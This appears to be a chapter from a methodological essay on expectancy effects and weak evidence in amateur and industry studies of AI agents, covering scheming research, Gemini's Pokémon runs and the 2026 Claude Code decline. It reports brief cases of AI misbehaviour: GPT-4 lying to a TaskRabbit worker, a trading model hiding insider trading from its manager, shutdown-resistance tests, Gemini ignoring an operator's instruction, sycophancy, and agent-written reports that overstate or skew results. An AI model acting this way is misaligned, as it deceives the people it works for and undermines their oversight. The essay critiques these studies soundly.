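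The Gardners had good answers to some of this. They had tested Washoe's vocabulary blind, showing her pictures that the person reading her signs couldn't see. An observer who doesn't know the answer can't give it away or read it into an unclear gesture, so these tests guard against both kinds of expectancy effect. Pfungst had tested Hans in essentially the same way, and Hans had failed, but Washoe passed. The Gardners also objected that Nim was a poor test of what apes can do, because a long succession of teachers had drilled him in a classroom, while Washoe had grown up among people who signed to her all day. The films of Washoe weaken that objection, since they show drilling and prompting too, but a few edited films are much less evidence than Terrace had for Nim.

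The blind tests only covered single signs, though, so they don't support the claim about sentences. Terrace and colleagues never disputed that apes can learn a substantial vocabulary, and that more modest claim held up because someone had tested it without knowing the right answers. Columbia Magazine later summarized Terrace's conclusion as saying that apes can't learn language, which is a bit stronger than his own statement that their language learning is "severely restricted".

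### From chimpanzees to scheming

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, think AI safety is repeating this history. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare the ape studies with research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the AI's developers or users don't want. They say the scheming research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in terms of what models want or believe when the evidence doesn't support that.

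One of their examples is a well-known story about GPT-4, which supposedly tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha and lied to him about being blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the web browsing for the model, and that the prompts and transcript aren't public. Retellings usually drop these details. (Their own retelling of Clever Hans has the trainer cueing the horse with a breath, which Pfungst had tested and found made no difference.)

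Their point about controls also helps in reading amateur reports. Some studies give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to let itself be shut down, and treat any failure to shut down as a warning sign. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story, where the model has to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, the study has shown that models handle contradictory instructions badly, and the result seemed alarming because of the shutdown story.

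They acknowledged that the analogy has limits, since chimpanzees weren't getting more capable every few months and AI models are. They also expected critics to defend anecdotes as a reasonable way to look for worst cases. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had already made a narrower version of that argument after seeing a model in a simulated trading job use an insider tip and hide this from its manager. They wrote that they were treating their single example as an "existence proof" and not drawing conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice.

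Summerfield and colleagues answer the general argument with the example of a tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in. One bad call doesn't tell you whether the player cheats or made a mistake. That's true, but it concerns frequency and motive, and a recording of the match would still prove that the player made the bad call. As with the deleted budget file, one transcript can prove that a model sent a false message to its manager, as long as it is complete enough to rule out prompting. The public record of the TaskRabbit story is not complete enough to do that.

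The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a partly critical reply in its newsletter. The Center defended mentalistic language as often clearer than a long mechanical description, and said that researchers can't fully prevent other people from exaggerating their results. It thought some of the criticisms didn't fairly reflect the field's need to move quickly. But it agreed that informal arguments and anecdotes need clear labels, and that the field could lose credibility without them. None of these points conflicts with the main recommendation to report how often a behaviour occurred, and under what circumstances, next to any striking example.

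### Why language models make cueing worse

Hans had to pick up a movement of a few millimetres at most, and he never got an answer right at distances beyond four and a half metres. A language model receives the operator's words directly, and he often states or implies what he hopes to see. Models also tend towards sycophancy, telling users what they seem to want to hear. This probably comes partly from training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreeable answers higher. Sycophancy amounts to an expectancy effect of the first kind, in which the observer's wishes change what the subject does.

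Even a small suggestion can change a model's answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments, including one by Chen and colleagues from 2025, in which models received multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as an answer that a person had supposedly given or one hidden in the question's metadata. The models frequently switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. (Elsewhere Summerfield and colleagues give this as the share of cases in which the hint went unmentioned, but the first version fits the original finding that models usually leave it out.) So if an agent's published reasoning never mentions its operator's suggestion, that doesn't prove the suggestion had no influence. When Pfungst asked his human subjects what signals he had been reading, they also gave plausible explanations, which were always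 wrong.

Cues also last longer with an agent. Hans reacted to each head movement once, but a sentence in an agent's persona file goes into every call to the model. If an operator writes on day 1 that the agent is curious and increasingly independent, any independence it shows on day 40 is partly a result of that sentence, even if the operator has said nothing since.

The second kind of expectancy effect gets worse too, because many operators ask a model to read the log for them. Asking it to find signs of growing independence puts the operator's expectation into the question, and a sycophantic model will probably find some. A better method is to give the model a mix of unlabelled excerpts from early and late in the run and ask it to rate each one on a fixed scale.

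Rosenthal's design would work well on agents and be much cheaper than it was with rats. An operator could give copies of the same saved agent to twelve volunteers, tell six that it becomes bolder with time and the other six that it becomes more cautious, and have each volunteer work with their copy for a week. Any difference in behavior between the two sets of agents, beyond chance, would have to come from the volunteers' expectations. The volunteers shouldn't score the logs, since their expectations could affect the scoring too.

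Rosnow and Rosenthal also recommend routinely using several experimenters, so that their different expectations partly cancel out. Amateurs could do this by sharing a setup with people who disagree with them about what it will do. An operator working alone can at least hide the conditions from himself, as some citizen scientists do, or ask someone who doesn't know what he hopes to find to write the prompts.

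## Gemini playing Pokémon under an independent developer

Joel Zhang, a software engineer not affiliated with Google, also worked alone, but in public. On 28 March 2025 he began streaming Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro on the video site Twitch as it played Pokémon Blue, a children's game from the 1990s. The player explores a region, trains creatures to fight, wins badges from eight gym leaders and finally beats a champion. Gemini became champion on 2 May, after 813 hours. Zhang then stopped changing his setup and started the game again. The second playthrough took 406.5 hours.

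Google's Gemini Team (2025) presented both runs in its technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, as a sign that the model could pursue a goal over a long period, and thanked Zhang for sharing his design.

### The parts of the harness

On each turn, Zhang's harness took a screenshot, drew a grid over it, and read facts such as the player's position from the game's memory. It sent all of this to Gemini and turned the reply into button presses. The data from memory mattered much more than the screenshots. Gemini had trouble reading the Game Boy screen, and when Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game, it played about as well.

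The harness also kept a text map that recorded what was on each tile Gemini explored, such as grass or water, and how often Gemini had visited it. Unexplored tiles stayed hidden. The harness compacted Gemini's context into summaries about every 100 turns and compressed those summaries again every 1,000 turns. Gemini also maintained a list of goals.

Other instances of Gemini helped the main one. A critic called Guidance Gemini reviewed its play every 25 turns, looked for hallucinations and suggested what to do next. A pathfinder planned routes by working through a search algorithm in text. A third solved boulder-pushing puzzles. Zhang added it near the end of the first run, after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in one cave by itself and then slowed down. Gemini wrote most of the prompts for the pathfinder and the boulder solver, so part of the harness was its own work, but Zhang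 decided which tools it needed.

### Why the second run took half as long

GamesRadar put the improvement down to "some tweaks by the creator". Quite a lot more than that had changed.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 813 hours | 406.5 hours |
| Model version | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp 03-25 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 |
| Harness | Changed as problems came up | Fixed |
| Interventions | Occasional | None reported |
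| Prompt | Could draw on knowledge of the game | Told to play as a complete newcomer |
| Route to the seventh gym | Avoided the Seafoam Islands | Went through them, a hard and optional detour |

Some of these changes could have slowed the second run. The detour must have added time, while the newcomer prompt could have either sped the run up or slowed it down. In the first run, Gemini had spent many hours looking for a drink of tea that exists only in later remakes, and Zhang wanted it to stop relying on such memories. The Gemini Team thought that the prompt had prevented several hallucinations but might also have kept the model from using correct knowledge at a few critical points.

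Luck also played a part. The Safari Zone, which limits each visit to 500 steps, took 17 attempts in the first run and 5 in the second. At one point in the first run, Gemini failed there because its bag was too full to accept an item it needed.

Zhang would have needed to run both model versions in both the early and the final harness, several times each, to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. The Gemini Team compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, in the same harness, and Pro progressed much faster. This shows that the model can make a big difference, but Pro and Flash probably differ far more than two versions of Pro released weeks apart. Zhang at least knew when his harness had changed, which users of a commercial agent often don't.

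### What Zhang disclosed

A public stream is good evidence that something happened. On one road in the game, a delay in the harness's button presses created a trap that doesn't exist for human players. Gemini was stuck there for four hours, then escaped by having one of its creatures fly it to a town. The Gemini Team pointed out that the model couldn't have learned about this trap from its training data, so it must have worked out the escape itself.

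Zhang was also fairly open about his own role. On his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he wrote that he occasionally stepped in during the first run to improve Gemini's general reasoning, but gave only one specific hint, which was to talk to a certain character twice to get a key because of a bug in the original game.

That list seems to be incomplete. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post from April 2025, describes Zhang instructing Gemini to stay on one floor of a villains' hideout and solve the maze there. Gemini refused and left the floor. On 14 April he gave it the pathfinder, and it solved the maze. Viewers could catch what the summary left out by watching the stream. Zhang may have considered the instruction too general to count as a hint, but an operator shouldn't have to make that judgement alone. A dated list of every message and change, like the table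 that Safdar and Saadeldin published for their architecture agent, would have let readers decide.

The public record also had a gap, since the timer and action counter were off for roughly the first 48 hours. Zhang later corrected the timer but not the counter, because nobody knew how many actions were missing.

For the second run he promised not to intervene unless Gemini became stuck because of a limitation of the system, in which case he would improve the harness and start over. This kept the run free of his interventions, but a failure of that kind would have led to another attempt. He had already restarted once, replacing a run that began on 17 May with a new one on 22 May so that viewers could watch it alongside a new run by Claude. He gave that reason openly, and there's no sign that the first attempt was going badly. Still, someone who reads only that an autonomous run succeeded wouldn't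 know about the abandoned start or the rule for restarting.

### The failed comparison with Claude

Claude Plays Pokémon, a stream run by David Hershey of Anthropic, inspired Zhang's. In it, Claude played Pokémon Red, which is nearly identical to Blue. By mid-April 2025, Claude had taken about 215,000 actions and Gemini about 68,000, yet Gemini had got almost twice as far. Logan Kilpatrick, who led product work on Google's AI Studio, publicised Gemini's lead but added that Claude had "a different agent harness".

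This difference between the harnesses was large enough to ruin the comparison. Gemini received more detailed text labels and the text map, which helped a lot because neither model could see the game well. Claude had a tool that walked it to any reachable spot on the screen, while Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route halfway across a map, according to one commenter on the post. Both harnesses had a critic, but outsiders couldn't compare the prompts.

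Zhang himself warned viewers against the comparison, asking them not to treat the stream as a benchmark. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had done so much better, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

An anonymous tester then put Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 into nearly the same harness. In *Research Notes*, he wrote that he wasn't convinced Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. He suspected that Gemini might have got further on the streams only because it could recognise a tree that players must cut down, which Claude couldn't tell apart from other trees. The test was informal and he kept adjusting the harness, so it is weak evidence that the models were equal. But it shows how badge counts can mislead. Players must pass most obstacles in order, so one specific weakness can stop a model that would have managed everything after it.

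Another commenter objected that nobody had claimed the streams were a rigorous test, and that getting so far with a fairly light harness was still an achievement. That's a fair defence of what Gemini did, but it doesn't help anyone decide which model is better.

### "Agent panic"

A short passage headed "Agent Panic" in the Gemini Team's report describes what happened when Gemini's Pokémon were low on health, or on power points, which limit how often they can use each attack. The model's written reasoning repeatedly mentioned the need to heal them or escape. The team wrote that this "appears to correlate" with worse reasoning. For example, the agent sometimes stopped using the pathfinder while the condition lasted. The passage made headlines. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* was less careful than the report, describing the model as "repeatedly 'panicking'".

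They judged this by watching. They didn't define when an episode began, or report how many episodes there were or how often the agent used the pathfinder. Their supporting evidence was that people in the Twitch chat had noticed it too.

Gemini probably kept writing about healing, a sensible concern when its Pokémon were close to defeat. The claim that its reasoning got worse needs a comparison with how it played when they were healthy. Health tends to run low after many fights deep inside caves and hideouts, where the mazes are hard and the agent may have been lost for hours, so it might have played just as badly there at full health. It may also have needed the pathfinder less, since the two escape methods the team mentioned take the player straight out of a dungeon. Some of the repetition could have come from long contexts rather than danger. The team noticed that the agent tended to repeat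 earlier actions instead of making new plans when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens.

The viewers don't add much independent support. Once people have a name for panic, they look for it whenever the health bar is low, and they are unlikely to comment when Gemini keeps using the pathfinder with a badly weakened team. The viewers couldn't have cued the agent, though, because Zhang let the chat interact with it only after it had finished the first game.

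The simplest check would be to go through Zhang's logs and count pathfinder calls per hundred turns at high and low health, within the same dungeon. An experiment could go further, because an emulator can save the exact state of a game:

- Take a few dozen saved games from inside dungeons and make two copies of each, identical except for the team's health. Remove the escape methods from both, ask the agent to reach a particular staircase, and compare how often it calls the pathfinder and how often it arrives.
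- If low health makes it play worse, keep health low in both copies but delete the repeated worries from one agent's context. If that agent does better, the worried text was part of the cause.

A program could count the tool calls and arrivals. Any grading of the reasoning itself should be blind, with the references to health removed.

### An earlier kind of panic

*POKÉLLMON* (Hu, Huang and Liu, 2024) described a similar idea a year before Zhang's stream. In its experiments, GPT-4 fought single battles against a scripted opponent. Each turn, a player either attacks or switches to another creature, and switching gives the opponent a free turn. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason in writing before each move, it sometimes switched several times in a row against a strong opponent and lost. They called this "panic switching".

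Unlike the Gemini Team, they counted how often the behavior occurred. Across 100 battles per method, 6.21 percent of GPT-4's switches came directly after another switch when it answered without written reasoning, and 10.77 percent when it reasoned first. Voting among three separate answers reduced the rate to 1.99 percent.

Most of the rise in back-to-back switches can be explained by GPT-4 switching more often overall with written reasoning, in 26.15 percent of its actions instead of 17.05 percent. A player who switches more will also switch twice in a row more often. If the share of back-to-back switches had only grown in proportion, it would have reached about 9.5 percent. The figures also don't separate strong opponents from weak ones, although the behaviour's name implies that danger triggers it. The fall in the win rate from 58 to 54 out of 100 could easily be chance.

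This does not replicate Google's observation, because the model and task were different, and the model switched too often rather than forgetting a tool. At most, it makes it somewhat more plausible that a model will choose a worse move after writing at length about a threat.

Researchers have since used "panic" for other behaviours. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) use "panic behavior" for weak models that make a small mistake in battle and then compound it, and they cite Google's report as an earlier observation of the same thing. They also use "panic" for a Qwen model that kept recalculating damage until its time to act ran out. Someone who only counted papers would think that several teams had confirmed one phenomenon. Karten and colleagues add that having a critic review the agent's play reduces panic, and that the earlier streams had no critic. But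 Zhang's harness did have one, and the Gemini Team still reported panic.

### Two models in one harness

Zhang's next comparison was much better. In late 2025, he had Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Crystal side by side in his harness, as he described in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Crystal is longer than Blue and has sixteen badges. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro won all sixteen and beat Red, the hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four.

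The size of the advantage is less certain. Aigazine reported that Gemini 3 Pro needed about 24,178 turns. 前沿哨所's *AI Agent Showdown* (2025) reported that it used half as many turns as the older model and 60 percent fewer tokens. But Aigazine also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished after about 42,108 turns, which is hard to reconcile with four badges. Quantum Zeitgeist's larger figure, an eightfold difference, is an estimate, and if the older model never finished, nobody can know how long it would have taken.

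Both Gemini models used the same harness, so this test avoided the main confound in the Claude comparison. Zhang had developed the original version of the harness around Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any bias in the design probably favoured that model, which lost. Turns were a better measure than hours this time, because Gemini 3 Pro was often unavailable and downtime doesn't add turns. Readers quoted Zhang's remark about its "long spans of downtime" in a Hacker News thread started by alphabetting, *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*.

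The comparison was still limited to one run per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro went in circles at a lighthouse, and on another attempt it might have got through quickly. A gap of sixteen badges to four is probably too big to be all luck, so Gemini 3 Pro was very likely the better player. But one race isn't enough to tell whether it was usually twice as fast or eight times as fast. Gemini 3 Pro may also have trained on published accounts of its predecessor's mistakes, which would help it at Pokémon without making it a better planner in general.

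### Shared rules

Karten and colleagues tried to make such results comparable across teams. They noted that earlier projects had used different games and harnesses, and that even "steps", "actions" and "turns" had no shared definitions. Their speedrunning contest covers the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader, with fifteen fixed milestones, and measures time and actions. Because the segment is short, they could run each model more than once.

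They tested five leading models in one harness and published the range across runs as well as the average. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took anywhere from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes, more than a threefold difference with the same model, harness and task. Zhang's two runs of Pokémon Blue differed by a factor of two. Sonnet's times varied the most of the five, and luck should even out somewhat over a whole game, but chance alone might have produced a good part of the difference between Zhang's runs. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* gives a rough guess that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, or perhaps a year of play.

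Changing the harness had an even larger effect. Without one, leading models made essentially no progress. In general-purpose coding harnesses such as Claude Code, they lost track of where they were in the game, but the same models succeeded in the harness built for Pokémon.

Even under shared rules, the game keeps running while the agent thinks, so an agent that needs few steps but thinks slowly does badly on time. One team used the fewest steps, 649 against the winner's 1,608, but finished fifth on time. A harness that treats every model identically may also suit one of them better. The tester in *Research Notes* found that Claude worked well with the game's text in several pieces, Gemini needed it as one block before the screenshot, and o3 needed it in a separate message.

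Finishing a Pokémon game is no longer a good way to tell which leading model is best. By early 2026, leading models had completed Red, Blue, Crystal and Emerald in various harnesses, though no openly available model had completed any of them by March. Claude caught up later. A post from 16 May 2026, listed beneath *Research Notes*, is titled "A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon".

In the Emerald contest, an average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes and the best speedrunner 18 minutes. The fastest agent that relied on a language model throughout took 1 hour 29 minutes. The winner took 40 minutes, but its language model had written scripts for each stage beforehand, and small neural networks trained on those scripts played the game.

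## Users' logs of a decline in Claude Code

Unlike Zhang, people who use Claude Code depend on a harness that Anthropic updates. In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo complained on the code-sharing site GitHub that Claude had become too unreliable for complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified her as a senior director at the chip maker AMD.

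Her complaint rested on an analysis by Ben Vanik, which he also posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). It covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks, which are passages of reasoning that the model writes before it acts. The logs came from work on a compiler and on drivers for graphics chips, with many agents running at once. Laurenzo and Vanik were expert outside users, and they count as amateurs only because they chose what to measure after the trouble had started.

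### Reads per edit

The main measure was how many files the agent read for each edit it made. An agent that reads the surrounding code first is less likely to break it, and a script can count reads and edits without judging their quality.

| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
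| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In the report, Vanik accused Anthropic of cutting the model's thinking and then hiding the cut. The text of the thinking gradually disappeared from the logs between 5 and 12 March, but each block still carried a coded signature. In 7,146 blocks that had both, the signature closely tracked the length of the text (a correlation of 0.971, where 1 is perfect). Vanik used the signatures to estimate the length of a typical block at about 2,200 characters in early February, 720 by the end of that month, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March.

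Those estimates support the first half of the accusation better than the second. They suggest that thinking got shorter while users could still read all of it, and no shorter when the text disappeared. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in a Hacker News thread, *Issue*, that the company had only changed the display. He pointed instead to two other changes. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had switched the default to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to think. In early March it had lowered the default effort setting.

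### What Anthropic found

On 23 April, Anthropic published a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

The first was the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium on 4 March because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and the waits much shorter. It later called the decision wrong and reversed it on 7 April.

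The second was a bug, introduced on 26 March. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour, so it changed Claude Code to discard the old reasoning once, at that point. The bug made Claude Code keep discarding reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

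The third was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it on 16 April and removed it on 20 April.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and the company's own daily use of the product. It only appeared in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that staff were using different builds from the public. The length limit had shown no sign of harm in weeks of testing. Anthropic only found the problem when it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop.

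| Date | What users reported | What Anthropic confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | Fewer reads per edit, shorter thinking | No fault; adaptive thinking became the default on 9 February |
| From 4 March | Claude Code seems less intelligent | Lower default effort, reversed 7 April |
| 5–12 March | Thinking disappears from the logs | A display change, according to Cherny |
| From 6 March | Cached text expires after five minutes instead of an hour | An intentional change, according to a member of staff; not in the postmortem |
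| From 26 March | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits running out early | Bug that kept discarding reasoning, fixed 10 April |
| From 16 April | Nothing specific, though complaints continued | Length limit in the prompt, removed 20 April |

The users were right that Claude Code had got worse. They were also partly right about the cause, since Anthropic had deliberately reduced how much the model thought by default. They couldn't show that the company had hidden thinking to conceal this, or that it was trying to save computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic denied the second claim. A week later, the company told a reporter that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026). That makes saving computing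 power a plausible motive but doesn't show that it was the reason for this decision.

Users also sometimes found a real change but linked it to the wrong symptom, or gave up on it too easily. Sean Swanson examined 119,866 requests and found that the shorter cache lifetime began on 6 March. The cache stores text the model has already processed, so reusing it costs less. After the postmortem, the blog post *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) concluded that the bug was the real cause and Swanson's explanation was wrong. But the bug arrived twenty days after the shift he measured, so it can't have caused it. Both changes could have drained users' limits.

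### The fall that came too early

InfoQ wrote that the symptoms in the log study closely match the three confirmed causes. The dates fit much less well. Vanik's logs end on 1 April, before the length limit existed, and they overlap with the bug for only a week. Of the three changes, only the effort setting was in force while the ratio was 2.0. Even that may not have affected these sessions, because the report's author wrote on Hacker News that he had effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking turned off, though he didn't say since when.

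About three quarters of the decline also came before 4 March, if 6.6 is the starting point and 2.0 the end. The ratio was 5.2 in the week of 9 February, 2.8 a week later and 3.2 in the last week of the month.

The new model could explain the early drop in the ratio. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and the logs start on 30 January, so the earliest sessions must have used an older model. Several people in the Hacker News thread preferred Opus 4.5, and one complained of the newer model's "bias towards action". A model that tends to start editing sooner would lower the ratio even if nothing was broken.

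Adaptive thinking is another possible cause. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, Cherny looked at sessions from a user who was already on high effort and found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. He said his team was investigating. The postmortem doesn't mention this problem, and Anthropic hasn't said what the investigation found.

### Weaknesses of the log study

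The simplest explanation for the early fall may be that the work changed. Vanik did not have the agent repeat a fixed set of tasks each week. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of the compiler, and by early March he was running five to ten or more across ten projects. Tracing a fault through unfamiliar code takes more reading and less editing than writing a new component. The ratio was 21.8 in the first three days of the logs and 6.3 the following week. That 71 percent fall is as large as the one in the headline, and it came before every change in the table above.

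The agents had also added 191,000 lines of code in one weekend during the good period, and a commenter asked whether this had left the codebase too messy for any model to work on. The growing use of sub-agents, which the main agent starts to do part of a job, could distort the figures too. If a sub-agent reads a file and the main agent then edits it, the edit may look as though no agent had read the file first.

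The missing logs matter more than the report indicates. Vanik wrote that Claude had deleted his January logs, and Claude Code also deletes old logs automatically unless the user changes a setting. The good fortnight supplies only about 16,000 of the 234,760 tool calls. Most of February's requests to the model must also be missing, because the report lists 5,608 user prompts that month but only 1,498 requests, and answering a prompt takes at least one request. The report marks January's count as incomplete but not February's, which it compares with 119,341 requests in March to get an 80-fold increase. *Thinking Depth Regression* repeated that figure, along with an estimated rise in monthly cost from $345 to $42,121 that has the same flaw.

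Vanik also wrote a script that detected phrases such as "good stopping point" and told the agent to continue. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he had added each phrase in response to an incident, and he apparently built the script only after the trouble began. Searching the older logs for the full list of phrases would have been a fairer comparison. The script was also an intervention, because the agent read its instructions to continue.

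Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report about its own logs, and ended it with a plea to "give me back my ability to think". Anyone with the files could repeat the counts, but Claude's role makes the interpretation less trustworthy, and the tables don't support some of it. The report names 5 p.m. as the hour with the shortest thinking, although its own table gives a lower figure for 7 p.m. It also claims that the gap between the best and worst hours grew from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold after the thinking text disappeared, which would suggest that Anthropic had begun rationing thinking at busy times. But the larger figure depends on 13 thinking blocks at 1 a.m. Without that hour and another that has only 50 blocks, the gap is 2.6-fold again.

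The report describes the model's admissions of laziness as "unprompted", although it also states that they came after the user had pointed out the mistakes. Stark described Molty's confession in the same way.

Vanik still had reason to think Claude Code had declined, since he was interrupting the agent far more often and many other people had similar complaints at the time. But we can't tell from his logs how much of the fall in the ratio was due to Anthropic and how much to his own change of workload.

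### The complaints of September 2025

Users had made similar complaints the year before. In August and early September 2025, they reported that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent, and Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that serve its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another corrupted the output of several models for between four days and just over a week. The third, a compiler fault, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

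Anthropic said that the bugs had produced different symptoms on different platforms, creating "a confusing mix of reports" with no single apparent cause. Such reports can easily look like ordinary grumbling, since some people always think their favourite model has got worse. If a fault spoils one answer in six, a user who gets a bad one can't tell it from the bad answers that the model gives anyway. The people affected also use different models and describe different problems, while other users say that everything is fine. Willison (2025) quoted a status notice that dated the Sonnet 4 problem from 5 August, with the impact increasing from 29 August, so for more than three weeks there was probably very little to notice.

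The company had the same difficulty in 2026. It began investigating in early March but couldn't at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its own use reproduced the problems. The complaints were often ambiguous. One Hacker News user found that he was swearing at Claude about twice as often per message as before, and wrote that either the model or his patience had degraded.

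These two episodes show that a wave of complaints deserves an investigation. They can't be used to estimate how often such complaints are right, because a company that finds nothing wrong has little reason to publish a postmortem.

### Detecting a change and explaining it

An agent can change while its model name stays the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects how an AI system behaves for users without corresponding public disclosure. The change can be to the model, the system prompt, the safety filters, the routing of requests, or the amount of computation for each answer. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned model names, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat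 through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

Not every change to Claude Code was silent in this sense. Anthropic says that it announced the lower effort setting in a dialog inside the program, although *Thinking Depth Regression* claims that the company told nobody. The length limit wasn't public until the postmortem. All three confirmed changes were in the product around the model, so the notes of an operator who recorded only "Opus 4.6" would have shown none of them.

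Outsiders can sometimes detect changes very cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a model as served by a particular company. A model gives each possible next token a probability before picking one, and some companies return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers averaged each token's logarithms over 24 queries, did the same for the next 24, and took the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They flagged a change when this difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

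The method found 37 suspected changes in a little over four months, but it can't show what changed. Two of the companies contacted didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details. The method would also have missed all three changes to Claude Code, because it queries the model directly and Anthropic says direct access was unaffected.

Testing on a fixed set of coding tasks comes closer to what users experience, but it takes a lot of data to detect a small change. Commenters on Laurenzo's complaint pointed out that MarginLab, an independent tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day, showed no problem. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the success rate has to change by about 13.8 percent for one day's result to be significant, and by 2.3 percent over four weeks, or 1,400 tasks. The length limit lasted four days, far too short for the tracker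 to detect a 3 percent drop. The tracker would probably have missed the bug too, unless it left some sessions idle for an hour. Its normal results were therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

Vanik could have made a smaller version from his own work by saving the state of the code before each of, say, thirty typical tasks and having Claude Code repeat them every week. A fall in reads per edit on those tasks couldn't come from a change in the work. To look for the cause, he could then have rerun them with one setting changed at a time. Claude Code let users choose the effort level, turn off adaptive thinking and replace the system prompt, so he could have tested all three without Anthropic's help. Someone who didn't know which settings produced each result should judge them.

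One user in the Hacker News thread tried part of this informally. He had kept effort on high since Opus 4.6 came out and had still noticed a decline. When he turned off adaptive thinking, Claude Code felt as good as it had before March, though it used up his allowance about 40 percent faster. He judged this by feel after one night and knew which setting he was using, so his expectations could easily explain the improvement. But adaptive thinking is one of the few suspected causes introduced early enough to explain the fall in mid-February, so his comparison is well worth repeating on saved tasks.

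## One researcher's 306-day log of a persistent agent

Vanik had two months of logs and had already lost many of the early ones. Anas Alzahrani, a physician-scientist, reported on ten months with his own agent. It ran on OpenClaw on a rented server and helped with manuscripts, teaching material, software and social media posts. He published *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) in May and revised it in December to cover 31 January to 2 December. He followed a written measurement framework, which most hobbyists don't, but his study otherwise has the usual weaknesses of one operator, one agent and no comparison.

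### What he counted

Alzahrani recovered 234,302 records from the main agent, covering 280 of the 306 dates. A record is one logged event, such as a message or a tool call. One request can produce dozens of records, so the total depends on how finely the harness logs events as well as on how much the agent did. The agent may not have been used on the other 26 dates, or the logs may be lost.

Of these records, 15,220 were messages with the "user" role. He may not have typed all of them, because harnesses can give the same label to automatic prompts. OpenClaw's default heartbeat alone would produce 48 prompts a day, and the log averages 54 user-role messages per recorded day.

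To measure output, he divided the agent's memory notes into 2,444 dated sections and counted those that matched a rule. In the May version, the rule covered words such as "drafted", "fixed", "deployed" and "sent", and excluded pure discussion and repeated notes about the same item. By December, 1,106 sections matched. These sections report that something got done, but the agent wrote at least some of them, so they may not all be true. Even an accurate note that the agent drafted a manuscript doesn't show whether Alzahrani accepted the draft, rewrote it or threw it away.

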